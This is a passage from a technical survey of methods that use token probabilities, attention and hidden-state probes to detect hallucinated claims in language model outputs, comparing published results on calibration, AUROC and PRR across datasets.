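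The merging step is impossible in an autoregressive model because its next-token distribution can depend on every earlier token. "Paris" and "Lyon" remain separate histories however similar the following words are. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) compares how many operations it takes to compute the probability of a particular token $K$ steps ahead when the vocabulary has $V$ tokens. The number grows as $KV^2$ for a Markov chain, where only the latest token matters, and as $V^{K-1}$ for an autoregressive model. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and ten steps, that is about 25 billion operations against about $2 \times 10^{42}$. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which requires a sum over every text that could come before it.

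### Summing over the top beams

Hashimoto and colleagues, in their study of labelled phrases, replaced the impossible sum with a short one. Their model was mT5 "base", fine-tuned to write out the phrases in a sentence together with their labels. Beam search, which extends several promising outputs in parallel, supplied the $k$ best complete outputs. They compared three confidence scores for a labelled span $s$:

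$$\mathrm{Span} = p(s \mid x, z)$$

$$\mathrm{AggSpan} = \frac{\sum_{z \in B} p(s \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)}{\sum_{z \in B} p(z \mid x)}$$

$$\mathrm{AggSeq} = \frac{\sum_{y \in Y_k,\; s \in y} p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y \in Y_k} p(y \mid x)}$$

$Y_k$ is the set of the $k$ best outputs, and $B$ is the set of distinct prefixes that precede the span's position in those outputs. Span is the span's ordinary conditional probability. AggSpan averages that probability over the prefixes in $B$, and AggSeq is the weighted share of complete outputs that contain the span.

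The table gives the ECE for spans labeled with a category and excludes words marked as belonging to none. AdaAggSeq is a version of AggSeq that adjusts the number of outputs to the sentence.

| Dataset | Span | AggSpan, k = 5 | AggSeq, k = 5 | AggSeq, k = 10 | AdaAggSeq, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel requests) | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| SNIPS (virtual assistant) | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
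| mTOP (voice assistant) | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| MIT-R (restaurant requests) | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| NER (named entities) | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| CHUNK (grammatical phrases) | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

With five outputs, AggSpan barely differed from Span, while AggSeq was much better calibrated on most datasets. This is surprising, because with exact sums the two methods have nearly the same target. Any output that contains $s$ consists of a prefix $z$, the span and some remaining text $r$. Summing over all such outputs gives

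$$\sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, z) \sum_{r} p(r \mid x, z, s) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, z)$$

because the probabilities of all possible remainders sum to 1. The right-hand side is the marginal that AggSpan approximates. The targets are identical if a span can occur only once in an output, as it can here because each labelled span has a fixed position. In free text, "1901" might occur twice, and adding up the probabilities at every possible position would give the expected number of occurrences.

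The difference must therefore come from limiting the sums to a few outputs. AggSpan omits the prefixes outside the beam but still uses the model's full distribution at the span. In the request for "diners in the area", four of the five best outputs have the same prefix and differ only in how they label "in the area", so averaging over prefixes only changes the score from 0.87 to 0.86. If all the outputs share a prefix, AggSpan equals Span.

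AggSeq leaves out every output outside the beam, no matter which part of that output is unusual, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A span that appears in all five remaining outputs therefore gets a score of 1. The phrase "in the area" appears as a location in only two of the five, so its score falls to 0.63.

That 0.63 is lower than it should be if the outputs were weighted by their ordinary probabilities. The Span scores in the example multiply to about 0.82 for the best output, so that output alone should have at least 82% of the weight, unless the model was unusually unsure whether to stop there. A likely explanation is that the beam search returned adjusted scores. Many implementations divide the log-probability by a function of length, which brings the candidates' weights closer together, much as a higher temperature would. If that happened here, much of AggSeq's advantage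 may come from lowering scores that were too high, and less from averaging over alternative outputs.

This would also help explain why a larger beam made AggSeq worse. With exact weights, the sixth to tenth outputs would have little influence and would bring the score closer to the true marginal. Instead, ECE rose on all six datasets, from 0.020 to 0.035 on ATIS. Hashimoto and colleagues point to the number of labelled spans. A restaurant request has about two, so there are few sensible ways to label it, and a beam of ten has to include poor ones. Each poor labelling differs from the best output somewhere, often at a correct span, which lowers that span's score. CHUNK sentences have about twelve labelled spans and many plausible alternatives, and the larger beam made little difference there.

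AdaAggSeq uses $k' = \max(2, \min(a + b, k))$ outputs, where $a$ is the number of labelled spans in the best output and $b$ is a constant chosen using a validation set. It had the lowest ECE on five of the six datasets. But these comparisons all measure calibration, so they don't show whether AggSeq is better than Span at ranking wrong spans below correct ones. Approximating the exact marginal more closely would not guarantee better calibration, since an overconfident model has overconfident marginals.

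### Estimating the marginal from samples

Random sampling avoids the bias of keeping only the best outputs. The simplest method is to generate $N$ outputs from the prompt and calculate the share that contain the span. For a marginal probability of 0.61, ten samples give a standard error of about 0.15, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 95 samples. To describe the model's unmodified distribution, the samples have to come from it.

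Averaging probabilities the model has already computed gives a more precise estimate than counting. In the gallery example, this means averaging the probability of "1901" after each sampled city instead of recording whether the model wrote it. With ten samples, the standard error falls only from 0.15 to 0.13, because most of the variation comes from which city the model picks.

The gain is much larger for rare strings. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GPT-2 writes each of 7,647 short word sequences. At each position in a sampled text, the method computes the probability that the model would write the whole sequence next. With 4,000 samples, the relative standard error was at most 20% for 79.7% of the sequences, compared with 11.4% for plain counting. Sequences of seven or more tokens never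 appeared in a reference set of four million samples, yet the method produced an estimate for all of them. Boyd and colleagues instead let the model sample only tokens consistent with the event, then reweight the results to correct for the restriction. In estimates of when a GPT-2 sentence will end, this reduced the variance sixfold for the same amount of computation.

Both methods need an event defined in terms of tokens, but a claim can appear in many wordings and positions. Suppose that among 100 sampled answers about the gallery, 50 contain "opened in 1901", 11 give the same year in other words, 20 give a different year and 19 mention no year. The exact phrase appears in 50% of the answers and the claim in 61%. Among the 81 answers that give an opening year, about 75% give 1901. Searching for "1901" alone would find most of the rewordings, but it would also count answers that give 1901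 as the year the founder died.

An entailment model can group the different wordings, as in semantic entropy, but someone still has to decide how to treat the 19 answers that give no year. Counting them against the claim adds claim-type uncertainty, while excluding them can hide a lack of knowledge, as it can with CCP.

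## How token probabilities behave inside and after an error

Gemma 7B's "Spanish" answer had one low-confidence token followed by high-confidence ones. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested whether wrong passages usually follow this pattern. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked passages that conflict with the source material or have no basis in it. They recomputed the model's probability distribution at every token for four open models (Mistral 7B Instruct and the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2). Each model's responses contained between 1,395 and 1,953 marked spans.

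Snel and Oh grouped the wrong tokens by position within the span and compared each group with the correct tokens. Entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first wrong token in all four models, but every signal they tried had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so these signals barely distinguish most wrong tokens from correct ones. The pattern also held for the second and later wrong spans in a response, so a new error tends to start with its own rise in uncertainty.

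A model conditions each token on the prefix, so once it has written the first token of a wrong name, the rest of that name is the likely continuation.

The average AUROC within single responses was similar to the pooled AUROC, so differences between easy and hard responses do not fully explain the result. However, the AUROC for individual responses varied widely. Some of that variation is unavoidable because a response with one wrong span has only one first wrong token to compare.

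The 0.8 may still overstate how well entropy detects errors. The first token of a correct name or date is also an open choice, but many other correct tokens are function words or word endings, which are easier to predict. Snel and Oh checked correct text by position in the response, which doesn't isolate the first tokens of correct phrases. Comparing the first tokens of wrong names with the first tokens of correct names would give a better estimate.

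### Which span scores keep the signal

Averaging over a wrong span dilutes the low probability of its first token, as it does for any single weak token. The product can also rank a wrong span above a correct one. If a wrong seven-token span starts with a probability of 0.20 and continues with six tokens at 0.95, its product is 0.147, higher than the 0.133 of a correct span with seven tokens at 0.75. The minimum ranks these two spans correctly, with 0.20 for the wrong span and 0.75 for the correct one.

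A rough calculation shows how much averaging can lower AUROC. If token scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and the first token has an AUROC of 0.80 while each later token has 0.52, then the average over seven tokens has an AUROC of about 0.67. Real token scores are neither normal nor independent, but averaging should still lower the AUROC.

This favours the first token, the minimum probability or the maximum entropy over any average. The first token works only if the span starts exactly where the error does. If a program cuts text into claims, the span may start with "She was born in", and the first token is then "She". The minimum probability and the maximum entropy still work when the span starts before the error, but they are also affected by unlikely tokens elsewhere in the span.

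### Errors that lead to further errors

An error can also affect the claims after it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions for *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one more false claim. Tested separately on these mistakes, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%, so many of the mistakes did not come from missing knowledge. The researchers used the term "snowballing" for this effect, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others that it would otherwise avoid.

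*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing through associations between words. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with the false continuation, just as mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. On this account, a false claim can have a high conditional probability because it fits an earlier false claim.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tracked token probabilities through long factual answers from open models of several sizes. At the first unsupported claim, token entropy rose sharply, then fell halfway back within one token, which agrees with Snel and Oh's result. Chakrabarti also compared each model's distribution with that of a larger reference model. The disagreement between them took three to five tokens to halve, so it outlasted the smaller model's uncertainty.

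Unsupported claims also tended to follow one another. For Qwen3-0.6B, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported. The rate was 1.08 times as high after an unsupported claim, which implies about 80%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 29% after a supported claim and 1.71 times as high after an unsupported one, which implies about 50%. The ratios are hard to compare across models because a rate of 74% can't rise by more than a factor of 1.35, but the gap in percentage points was also larger for Qwen3-8B, at about 21 compared with about 6 for Qwen3-0.6B.

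These figures do not establish that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for topic difficulty. But a model may be able to give accurate facts about a scientist's discoveries and none about her childhood, and it will then get several childhood facts wrong in a row even if the first error did not influence the others.

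An intervention provides more direct evidence. During generation, Chakrabarti reduced the probability of tokens on which the model and the larger reference model disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement constant. Unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%, but some of the improvement may come from the reference model's knowledge, since the adjustment uses its probabilities.

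On one benchmark, Qwen3-32B's estimated error rate rose from 11% at the start of a response to about 28% at the end, an increase of 153%. Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 63% to about 72%, an increase of 14%. The paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable refers to this faster decline in accuracy within a response, and it is misleading because the larger model had a lower error rate at both the start and the end.

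The more important result for detecting errors is that, in Qwen3-8B's answers, semantic entropy averaged 0.255 for the first false claim in a run and 0.167 for the false claims that followed directly. Across four models, there were 2,858 first claims and 10,900 later ones. Chakrabarti did not compare them with correct claims here, so the figures can't be converted into an AUROC. They do suggest that later errors in a run are harder to find than first errors and much more common.

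Chakrabarti concludes that a detector cannot find this kind of risk if it uses only the model's output distribution. That is plausible for a detector that looks at one position at a time. But a program can store the uncertainty from an earlier position and use the model's attention weights to determine which later positions it applies to.

### Focus: a penalty passed on through attention

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, built such a correction. Their method, Focus, works roughly as follows:

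1. Compute an uncertainty score $h_i$ for each token from its probability and entropy, with adjustments for the type of word and how common it is.
2. Keep the informative keywords and ignore the rest.
3. For each keyword, read how strongly the model attends to each earlier token, using the highest value among the attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention).
4. Add a penalty for attending to uncertain tokens.

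Without the other adjustments, the correction has the form

$$\hat h_i = h_i + \gamma \sum_{j<i} w_{ij}\,\hat h_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of the attention that goes to token $j$, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a model writes "Lyon" with an uncertainty of 1.60 and then "France" with 0.05. If 80% of the attention from "France" goes to "Lyon", 20% goes to an earlier keyword with an uncertainty of 0.10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the corrected score for "France" is 0.05 + 0.9 × (1.28 + 0.02) = 1.22. "France" now looks almost as doubtful as "Lyon".

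The penalty is useful if "Lyon" is wrong, but it produces a second false alarm if "Lyon" is an uncertain but correct guess. Attention is also only a rough guide to whether one claim depends on another. *HalluEntity* reports that passing uncertainty forward improved Focus, but that uncertainty-based methods in general flag too much correct text.

### TAD: a learned correction

Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that the right formula is too difficult to design by hand and should be learned from data. They call their method trainable attention-based dependency (TAD). It starts from the sum over true and false preceding tokens given in the previous section. Write $c_i$ for the estimated probability that token $i$ is true and $p_i$ for its token probability. A regression model $G_i$ replaces the unknown term, the probability of being right after a mistake:

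$$c_i = p_i\,c_{i-1} + G_i\,(1 - c_{i-1})$$

Suppose "Spanish" has a confidence of 0.30, and each token after it has $p_i = 0.95$ and $G_i = 0.10$. The next two tokens get confidences of 0.36 and 0.40 instead of 0.95. Rearranging the formula gives $c_i = G_i + (p_i - G_i)\,c_{i-1}$, so the influence of earlier confidence is multiplied by $p_i - G_i$, here 0.85, at each step. The correction therefore also lowers the scores of correct text for some distance after an error.

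Training takes four steps:

1. The language model answers questions that have reference answers, and the program records its token probabilities and attention weights.
2. Each token gets a label $\hat p_i$, which is 1 if the token appears anywhere in the reference and 0 if it does not. A second version mixes in AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well two texts agree in meaning. If the whole answer has an AlignScore of $s$, a token in the reference gets $(1+s)/2$ and any other token gets $s$.
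3. Solving the recursion for the unknown term gives the training target:

$$\tilde G_i = \frac{\hat p_i - p_i\,\hat p_{i-1}}{1 - \hat p_{i-1}}$$

4. A linear regression learns to predict this target from the attention that token $i$ pays to token $i-1$ in every layer and head, together with $p_i$ and the previous token's confidence.

The labels are crude. "Physician" counts as false if the reference has "doctor", while "the" almost always counts as true. The targets are also not proper probabilities, because they can exceed 1. With an AlignScore of 0.8, two successive tokens from the reference both get a label of 0.9, and if the second has a token probability of 0.30, its target is 6.3. With 0-or-1 labels, the target's denominator is zero whenever the previous token appears in the reference, so those cases need a special rule.

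### Whether a token is true and whether the model writes it

The recursion is based on an imagined model that writes only "true" and "false", so the probability of writing "true" can serve as the probability of being true. With ordinary words, writing a word and being true are different events, so using $p_i$ as the probability of truth requires a further assumption.

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) keeps the two apart. Let $F_i$ be the set of tokens that would be false at position $i$, given everything before it. The probability that the model writes a false token there is

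$$\sum_{v \in F_i} p(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The probability of writing a true token is 1 minus this sum, which equals $p_i$ only if the written token is the only true option. In the earlier example, "Her father was a", suppose that only "lawyer", with a probability of 0.05, would be false. The probability of a true token is then 0.95, but TAD would use 0.35 if the model wrote "doctor". With a common misconception, $p_i$ can instead be too high, such as 0.97 for a false token. Finding $F_i$ automatically is hard, as the 2021 paper acknowledges.

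$p_i$ is the probability that the model writes token $i$ after the preceding words. In the gallery example, the model gives "1901" a probability of 0.95 after "Paris", whether or not Paris is the right city. So it is also a mistake for the recursion to use $p_i$ as the probability that token $i$ is right given that the previous token is true.

TAD's third simplification is that it looks back only one token. The paper's argument for this choice is that the previous token received the most attention in 76% of cases in tests with Gemma 7B. But in "Paris in 1901", uncertainty about the city can affect the year's score only through "in". Focus, by contrast, can draw on any earlier keyword.

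The derivation therefore suggests a form for the correction but does not prove that $c_i$ is a probability of truth. The regression learns from labelled answers, so it can make up for some of these errors, but only tests can show how much.

### Results for TAD by task

The table gives the PRR for answers from Gemma 7B, with AlignScore as the measure of answer quality. A negative value means the answers were ranked worse than in a random order.

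| Dataset | Sequence likelihood | Perplexity | Focus | TAD, word labels | TAD with AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (summaries) | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.16 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| SamSum (summaries) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| CNN (summaries) | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| PubMedQA (long answers) | −0.15 | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| MedQUAD (long answers) | 0.01 | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
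| TruthfulQA (long answers) | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| CoQA (short answers) | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| SciQ (short answers) | 0.74 | −0.40 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

TAD helped most on XSum, where the plain scores were worse than random. On CoQA and TriviaQA, sequence likelihood did slightly better than either version of TAD. Vazhentsev and colleagues expected less benefit on short answers, since there is little earlier text to correct for. TAD beat both plain scores on five of the nine datasets with word labels and on six with AlignScore. The AlignScore version has an advantage in this table because AlignScore supplied some of its training labels and also graded the answers.

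TAD depends heavily on training data from the same task. Training it on the other eight datasets instead lowered its PRR on XSum from 0.26 to −0.07 with word labels and from 0.38 to 0.10 with AlignScore, but barely changed its PRR on CoQA.

Vazhentsev and colleagues revised the method for publication in 2025. The revised regression is trained in two stages and also takes as input the uncertainty scores it computed for earlier tokens. This probably addresses a mismatch in the first version, which was trained on the previous token's label but had only its own estimate for that token when used.

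### RAUQ: the same idea without labels

Some of the same researchers then developed a method that needs no training. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few attention heads normally attend strongly to the preceding token, but much less when the model writes something wrong. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B answered that he was holding a falcon, but the correct answer was gloves and a dagger. In one head, attention to the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon".

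Their method, recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification (RAUQ), uses this drop in three steps:

1. In each of the middle layers, pick the head that pays the most attention to the preceding token on average over the answer.
2. Start with $c_1 = p_1$ and compute a confidence for each later token, where $a_i$ is that head's attention from token $i$ to the token before it:

$$c_i = \alpha\,p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

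3. Average $-\ln c_i$ over the answer, and take the highest average among the layers as the uncertainty of the answer.

With $\alpha = 1$, the result ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. The researchers used $\alpha = 0.2$ for models without instruction tuning. For instruction-tuned models, they replaced the token probability with an entropy-based score and set $\alpha$ to 0.9.

Because RAUQ combines attention with earlier confidence, removing one part at a time shows what each contributes. These are mean PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B over 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations:

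| Token score | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Token probability only (perplexity) | 0.370 |
| Probability and earlier confidence, no attention | 0.330 |
| Probability and attention, no earlier confidence | 0.388 |
| Probability, attention and the previous token's probability | 0.399 |
| Full RAUQ | 0.413 |

Passing on confidence from earlier tokens without attention made the score worse than perplexity. Passing it on with attention raised the PRR from 0.388 to 0.413. So earlier confidence seems to help only if something indicates how much it should affect later tokens.

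RAUQ improves modestly on perplexity overall. On the same 12 datasets, its mean PRR was higher by 0.043 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.037 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.025 for Falcon 3 10B and 0.004 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Its mean AUROC across tasks and models was 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity. Focus had a lower mean PRR than perplexity for three of the four models. RAUQ adds only about 0.3% to the running time, so the small gain may be worthwhile for anyone who can read the model's attention weights.

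The same paper compared RAUQ with TAD on ten of the datasets. TAD had a mean PRR of 0.538 when trained on the target dataset and 0.220 when trained on the others. RAUQ scored 0.432. Plain perplexity averaged 0.385 on the same datasets, so TAD did worse than uncorrected perplexity when it had no training examples from the task.

All of these PRR results are for whole answers, so they don't show whether the corrected token scores identify which words are wrong. Passing uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones could make errors harder to locate by lowering the scores of correct words that follow them.

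RAUQ also has little signal for detecting an error when a model is confident from the first wrong token. The researchers read the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest uncertainty and the 20 with the lowest. Of the most uncertain answers, 95% were wrong. Of the least uncertain, 50% were also wrong, and most of those errors repeated common misconceptions.

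## Tests on outputs with annotated entities and claims

To test whether token scores can locate errors, researchers need outputs with the false parts marked. The available datasets differ in who marked the errors and what counts as one, and both affect which method looks best.

### Entities in ChatGPT's biographies

The HalluEntity dataset, on which CCP and plain log-probability had the same AUROC, comes from *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025). An earlier project had split biographies written by ChatGPT into short facts and marked whether Wikipedia supported each one. For HalluEntity, GPT-4o split 157 of these biographies into 18,785 "entities" and transferred the marks to them, and the researchers checked its work. They use the word "entity" loosely, so "is", "and" and even a comma each count as one. An average biography has 120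 entities, and about 15% of all entities are wrong.

Yeh and colleagues scored the biographies with 17 open models, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and gave each entity the average score of its tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Precision is the share of flagged entities that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong entities that the score flags. Both are measured at the cut-off that best balances them.

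| Score | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

In a typical biography with 18 wrong entities, log-probability would flag about 74 entities, including 13 of the wrong ones, while Focus would flag about 31, including 12 of the wrong ones. At its best cut-off, CCP flags practically everything.

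Flagging tokens by raw probability marks too much text, because correct names and dates often have low probabilities too. The journal version of the paper, *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a sentence that lists an actress's films. The films can come in any order, so the model divides its probability among several correct titles. The models also became more confident as a sentence went on, even though only 9% of the first six words were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. Log-probability therefore raised more false alarms early in sentences and missed more errors near the end.

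SAR and Focus use more context, but each has a weakness. In one biography that mentions "Santa Cruz" twice, deleting "Santa" or "Cruz" from the second mention barely changes the meaning, so SAR assigns the name low uncertainty. Focus passes uncertainty forward, which helps it find errors late in sentences, but it also flags many correct names.

Part of Focus's lead probably comes from its keyword filter. Roughly a third of words in named entities were wrong, compared with 18% of other words. At those rates, a score that flagged every named entity and nothing else would have an AUROC of about 0.58, as good as log-probability.

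The choice of model mattered much less than the choice of score. Using the larger of two models from the same family usually changed the results by less than 0.01, although Focus's AUROC rose by 0.12 between the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. No score did well where errors were rare. In biographies with fewer than 10% wrong entities, the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was about 0.2.

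None of the 17 models generated the biographies. To justify using them anyway, Yeh and colleagues generated biographies with three open models and scored each text with several others. The log-likelihoods from the generating model and the other models had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. This is only partly reassuring, because most tokens are easy for every model to predict, so the correlation can be high even if the models assign different probabilities to obscure names. ChatGPT was also not among the generating models tested.

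### Long answers checked by web search

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by scoring each answer with the model that wrote it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B for long, detailed answers about people, research, medicine and law. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out names, dates, quantities and citations and labelled each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. They counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

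The researchers compared token scores with two hidden-state probes. The linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations at one late layer and converts it into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The LoRA probe also includes small trained additions to the layers before it, which slightly change the model. The researchers trained both probes on about 25,000 labelled answers.

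Labelling every token of a wrong span as wrong would give a probe some incorrect training labels, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are false. The training therefore starts with a loss on every token and gradually shifts to one that depends only on the highest-scoring token in each span. The evaluation also uses the highest token score as the entity's score. When the score is perplexity, here $1/p$ for a single token, this ranks entities by their minimum token probability.

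These are the AUROCs for the 8B and 70B models:

| Score | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token perplexity | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
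| LoRA probe | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 |

With cut-offs that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct entities in the 70B model's LongFact answers, token perplexity detected 30% of the hallucinated entities, the linear probe 65% and the LoRA probe 72%.

The token scores were much better on short answers, and token entropy beat the linear probe for the 8B model. But Obeso and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all five trials or incorrectly in all five. This removes borderline cases, which probably makes the test easier.

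Semantic entropy needed ten new continuations for every entity, yet on long answers it was no better than the token scores. The continuations share any error that came before the entity, and they can move to another subject.

Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 on these long answers, well above its 0.57 on HalluEntity. Several differences in method could explain the gap. Obeso and colleagues used probabilities from the model that generated the text, took the maximum within each entity instead of the average, and did not count function words as entities.

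Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of annotations but evaluated single tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on LongFact, they report an AUROC of 0.46 for perplexity and 0.51 for entropy. Such a drop is plausible if the signal is mainly in the first token of a wrong name, as Snel and Oh found. However, the AUROC and accuracy listed for each probe are identical to four decimal places, which is a reason for caution about the paper's numbers.

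### What the probes learn from the labels

Claude supplied the labels used to train and test the probes. A person independently checked 50 of them and agreed with 84%. If 16% of the labels were wrong at random, the noise formula given earlier limits even a perfect detector to a measured AUROC of 0.84, but the LoRA probe reached 0.90. The labels may be more accurate than the check suggests, since a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate just under 10%, which would allow a score of 0.90. Or Claude's mistakes may follow patterns that a trained probe can learn, which would give the probe an unfair advantage over the token scores.

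Obeso and colleagues also relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, and the AUROC rose by about 0.01. This shows that the labels don't depend much on which of the two annotators wrote them, but both are Claude models and could make the same mistakes.

The probes also worked on text from other models. A LoRA probe trained on one model usually had an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal value on another model's answers, so it can't be relying only on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. It may partly detect obscure subjects or details that models often invent, or compare the text with information stored in the model it was trained on. The last explanation fits the finding that probes on larger models did better, although these probes also had more trainable parameters.

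Probes need suitable training data. When Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe only on short trivia answers, its AUROC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than that of a probe trained on long answers. On short answers, the probe trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below the one trained on short answers.

Asking the model directly was a poor substitute. When a model was shown a sentence from its own long answer and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, its replies had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68.

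### Claims labelled by agreement between samples

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, report a much larger gap between token entropy and probes. They gathered answers to 20,000 prompts from each of five models and labelled the claims in them without looking anything up:

1. The model writes a main answer, always taking the most probable token, and then 20 random samples.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the main answer into claims and marks where each one appears in the text.
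3. Claude decides whether each sample supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it.
4. The label is the number of contradictions divided by the number of samples that support or contradict the claim. A label of at least 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

SpanUQ is a probe with about 24 million parameters, trained on these labels. It takes the activations of three layers as input, proposes up to 32 spans and gives each an uncertainty score. The comparison includes a simpler probe, which is given the correct span boundaries, and SelfCheckGPT, which measures how far an answer agrees with ten other samples. Zhang and colleagues assign the answer's SelfCheckGPT score to every span in it.

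The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models on the agreement labels. The last column is the area under the risk curve (lower is better) for 2,000 human-labelled spans from Qwen3-14B. This area is the error rate among the spans kept, averaged as the share kept grows, starting with the least uncertain spans.

| Score | AUROC, agreement labels | Risk area, human labels |
|---|---|---|
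| Token entropy, averaged over the span | 0.57–0.60 | 0.138 |
| SelfCheckGPT, broadcast | 0.78–0.82 | 0.151 |
| Simple probe, given the boundaries | 0.86–0.89 | 0.098 |
| SpanUQ | 0.91–0.94 | 0.076 |
| Random order | 0.50 | 0.185 |

Token entropy trails SelfCheckGPT by about 0.2 on the agreement labels but beats it on the human ones.

One reason for SelfCheckGPT's high AUROC is that the comparison pools spans from all answers. Suppose 5% of the spans are wrong in half of the answers and 50% in the other half. A broadcast score that only distinguishes these two groups would have a pooled AUROC of 0.78, without ranking any span above another in the same answer. Zhang and colleagues report that SpanUQ ranked the more uncertain span higher in 94% of pairs from the same answer, again according to the agreement labels. This result is the most relevant to locating errors, but they give no matching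 figure for token entropy.

The labels also favour SelfCheckGPT, because the labels and SelfCheckGPT both compare the main answer with other samples from the same model. An error that the model repeats in every sample gets a label of zero. Five human annotators each judged 400 spans and had to cite an outside source for every judgement. They found errors in 77.7% of the 291 spans with a label of at least 0.5, and in 8.6% of the other 1,709. About 147 of the roughly 373 errors, or two in five, therefore count as correct under the agreement labels.

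The reverse mistake, a high label on a correct span, was less serious. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 such spans, and in 40 of them the samples did contradict each other. In those 40, the label correctly described the model's uncertainty, even though the claim was true.

The reversal on human labels is more surprising because the human test should also suit a broadcast score. The annotators judged 2,000 spans drawn at random from many answers, so very few pairs came from the same answer. Even so, token entropy did slightly better than SelfCheckGPT. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of the spans would lower the error rate among the rest from 18.6% to 15.2% with token entropy, 16.1% with SelfCheckGPT and 10.5% with SpanUQ. The difference between token entropy and SelfCheckGPT is only about 15 errors out of 373 and could be partly due to chance, but it does not support the 0.2 gap in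 AUROC.

The evidence for SpanUQ's own advantage is stronger, because it had the lowest risk area on human judgements not used in its training. The size of its lead over token scores is less certain. Zhang and colleagues averaged entropy over whole claims, which dilutes the effect of a single uncertain token, and they did not test the maximum entropy or the minimum probability.

### Spans in many languages

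In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 shared task, teams marked hallucinated spans in model outputs in 14 languages. The main metric is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters marked by both the system and the annotators divided by the number marked by either. Even small differences in boundaries lower the score. If the annotators mark "1931" and a system marks "in 1931", the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57.

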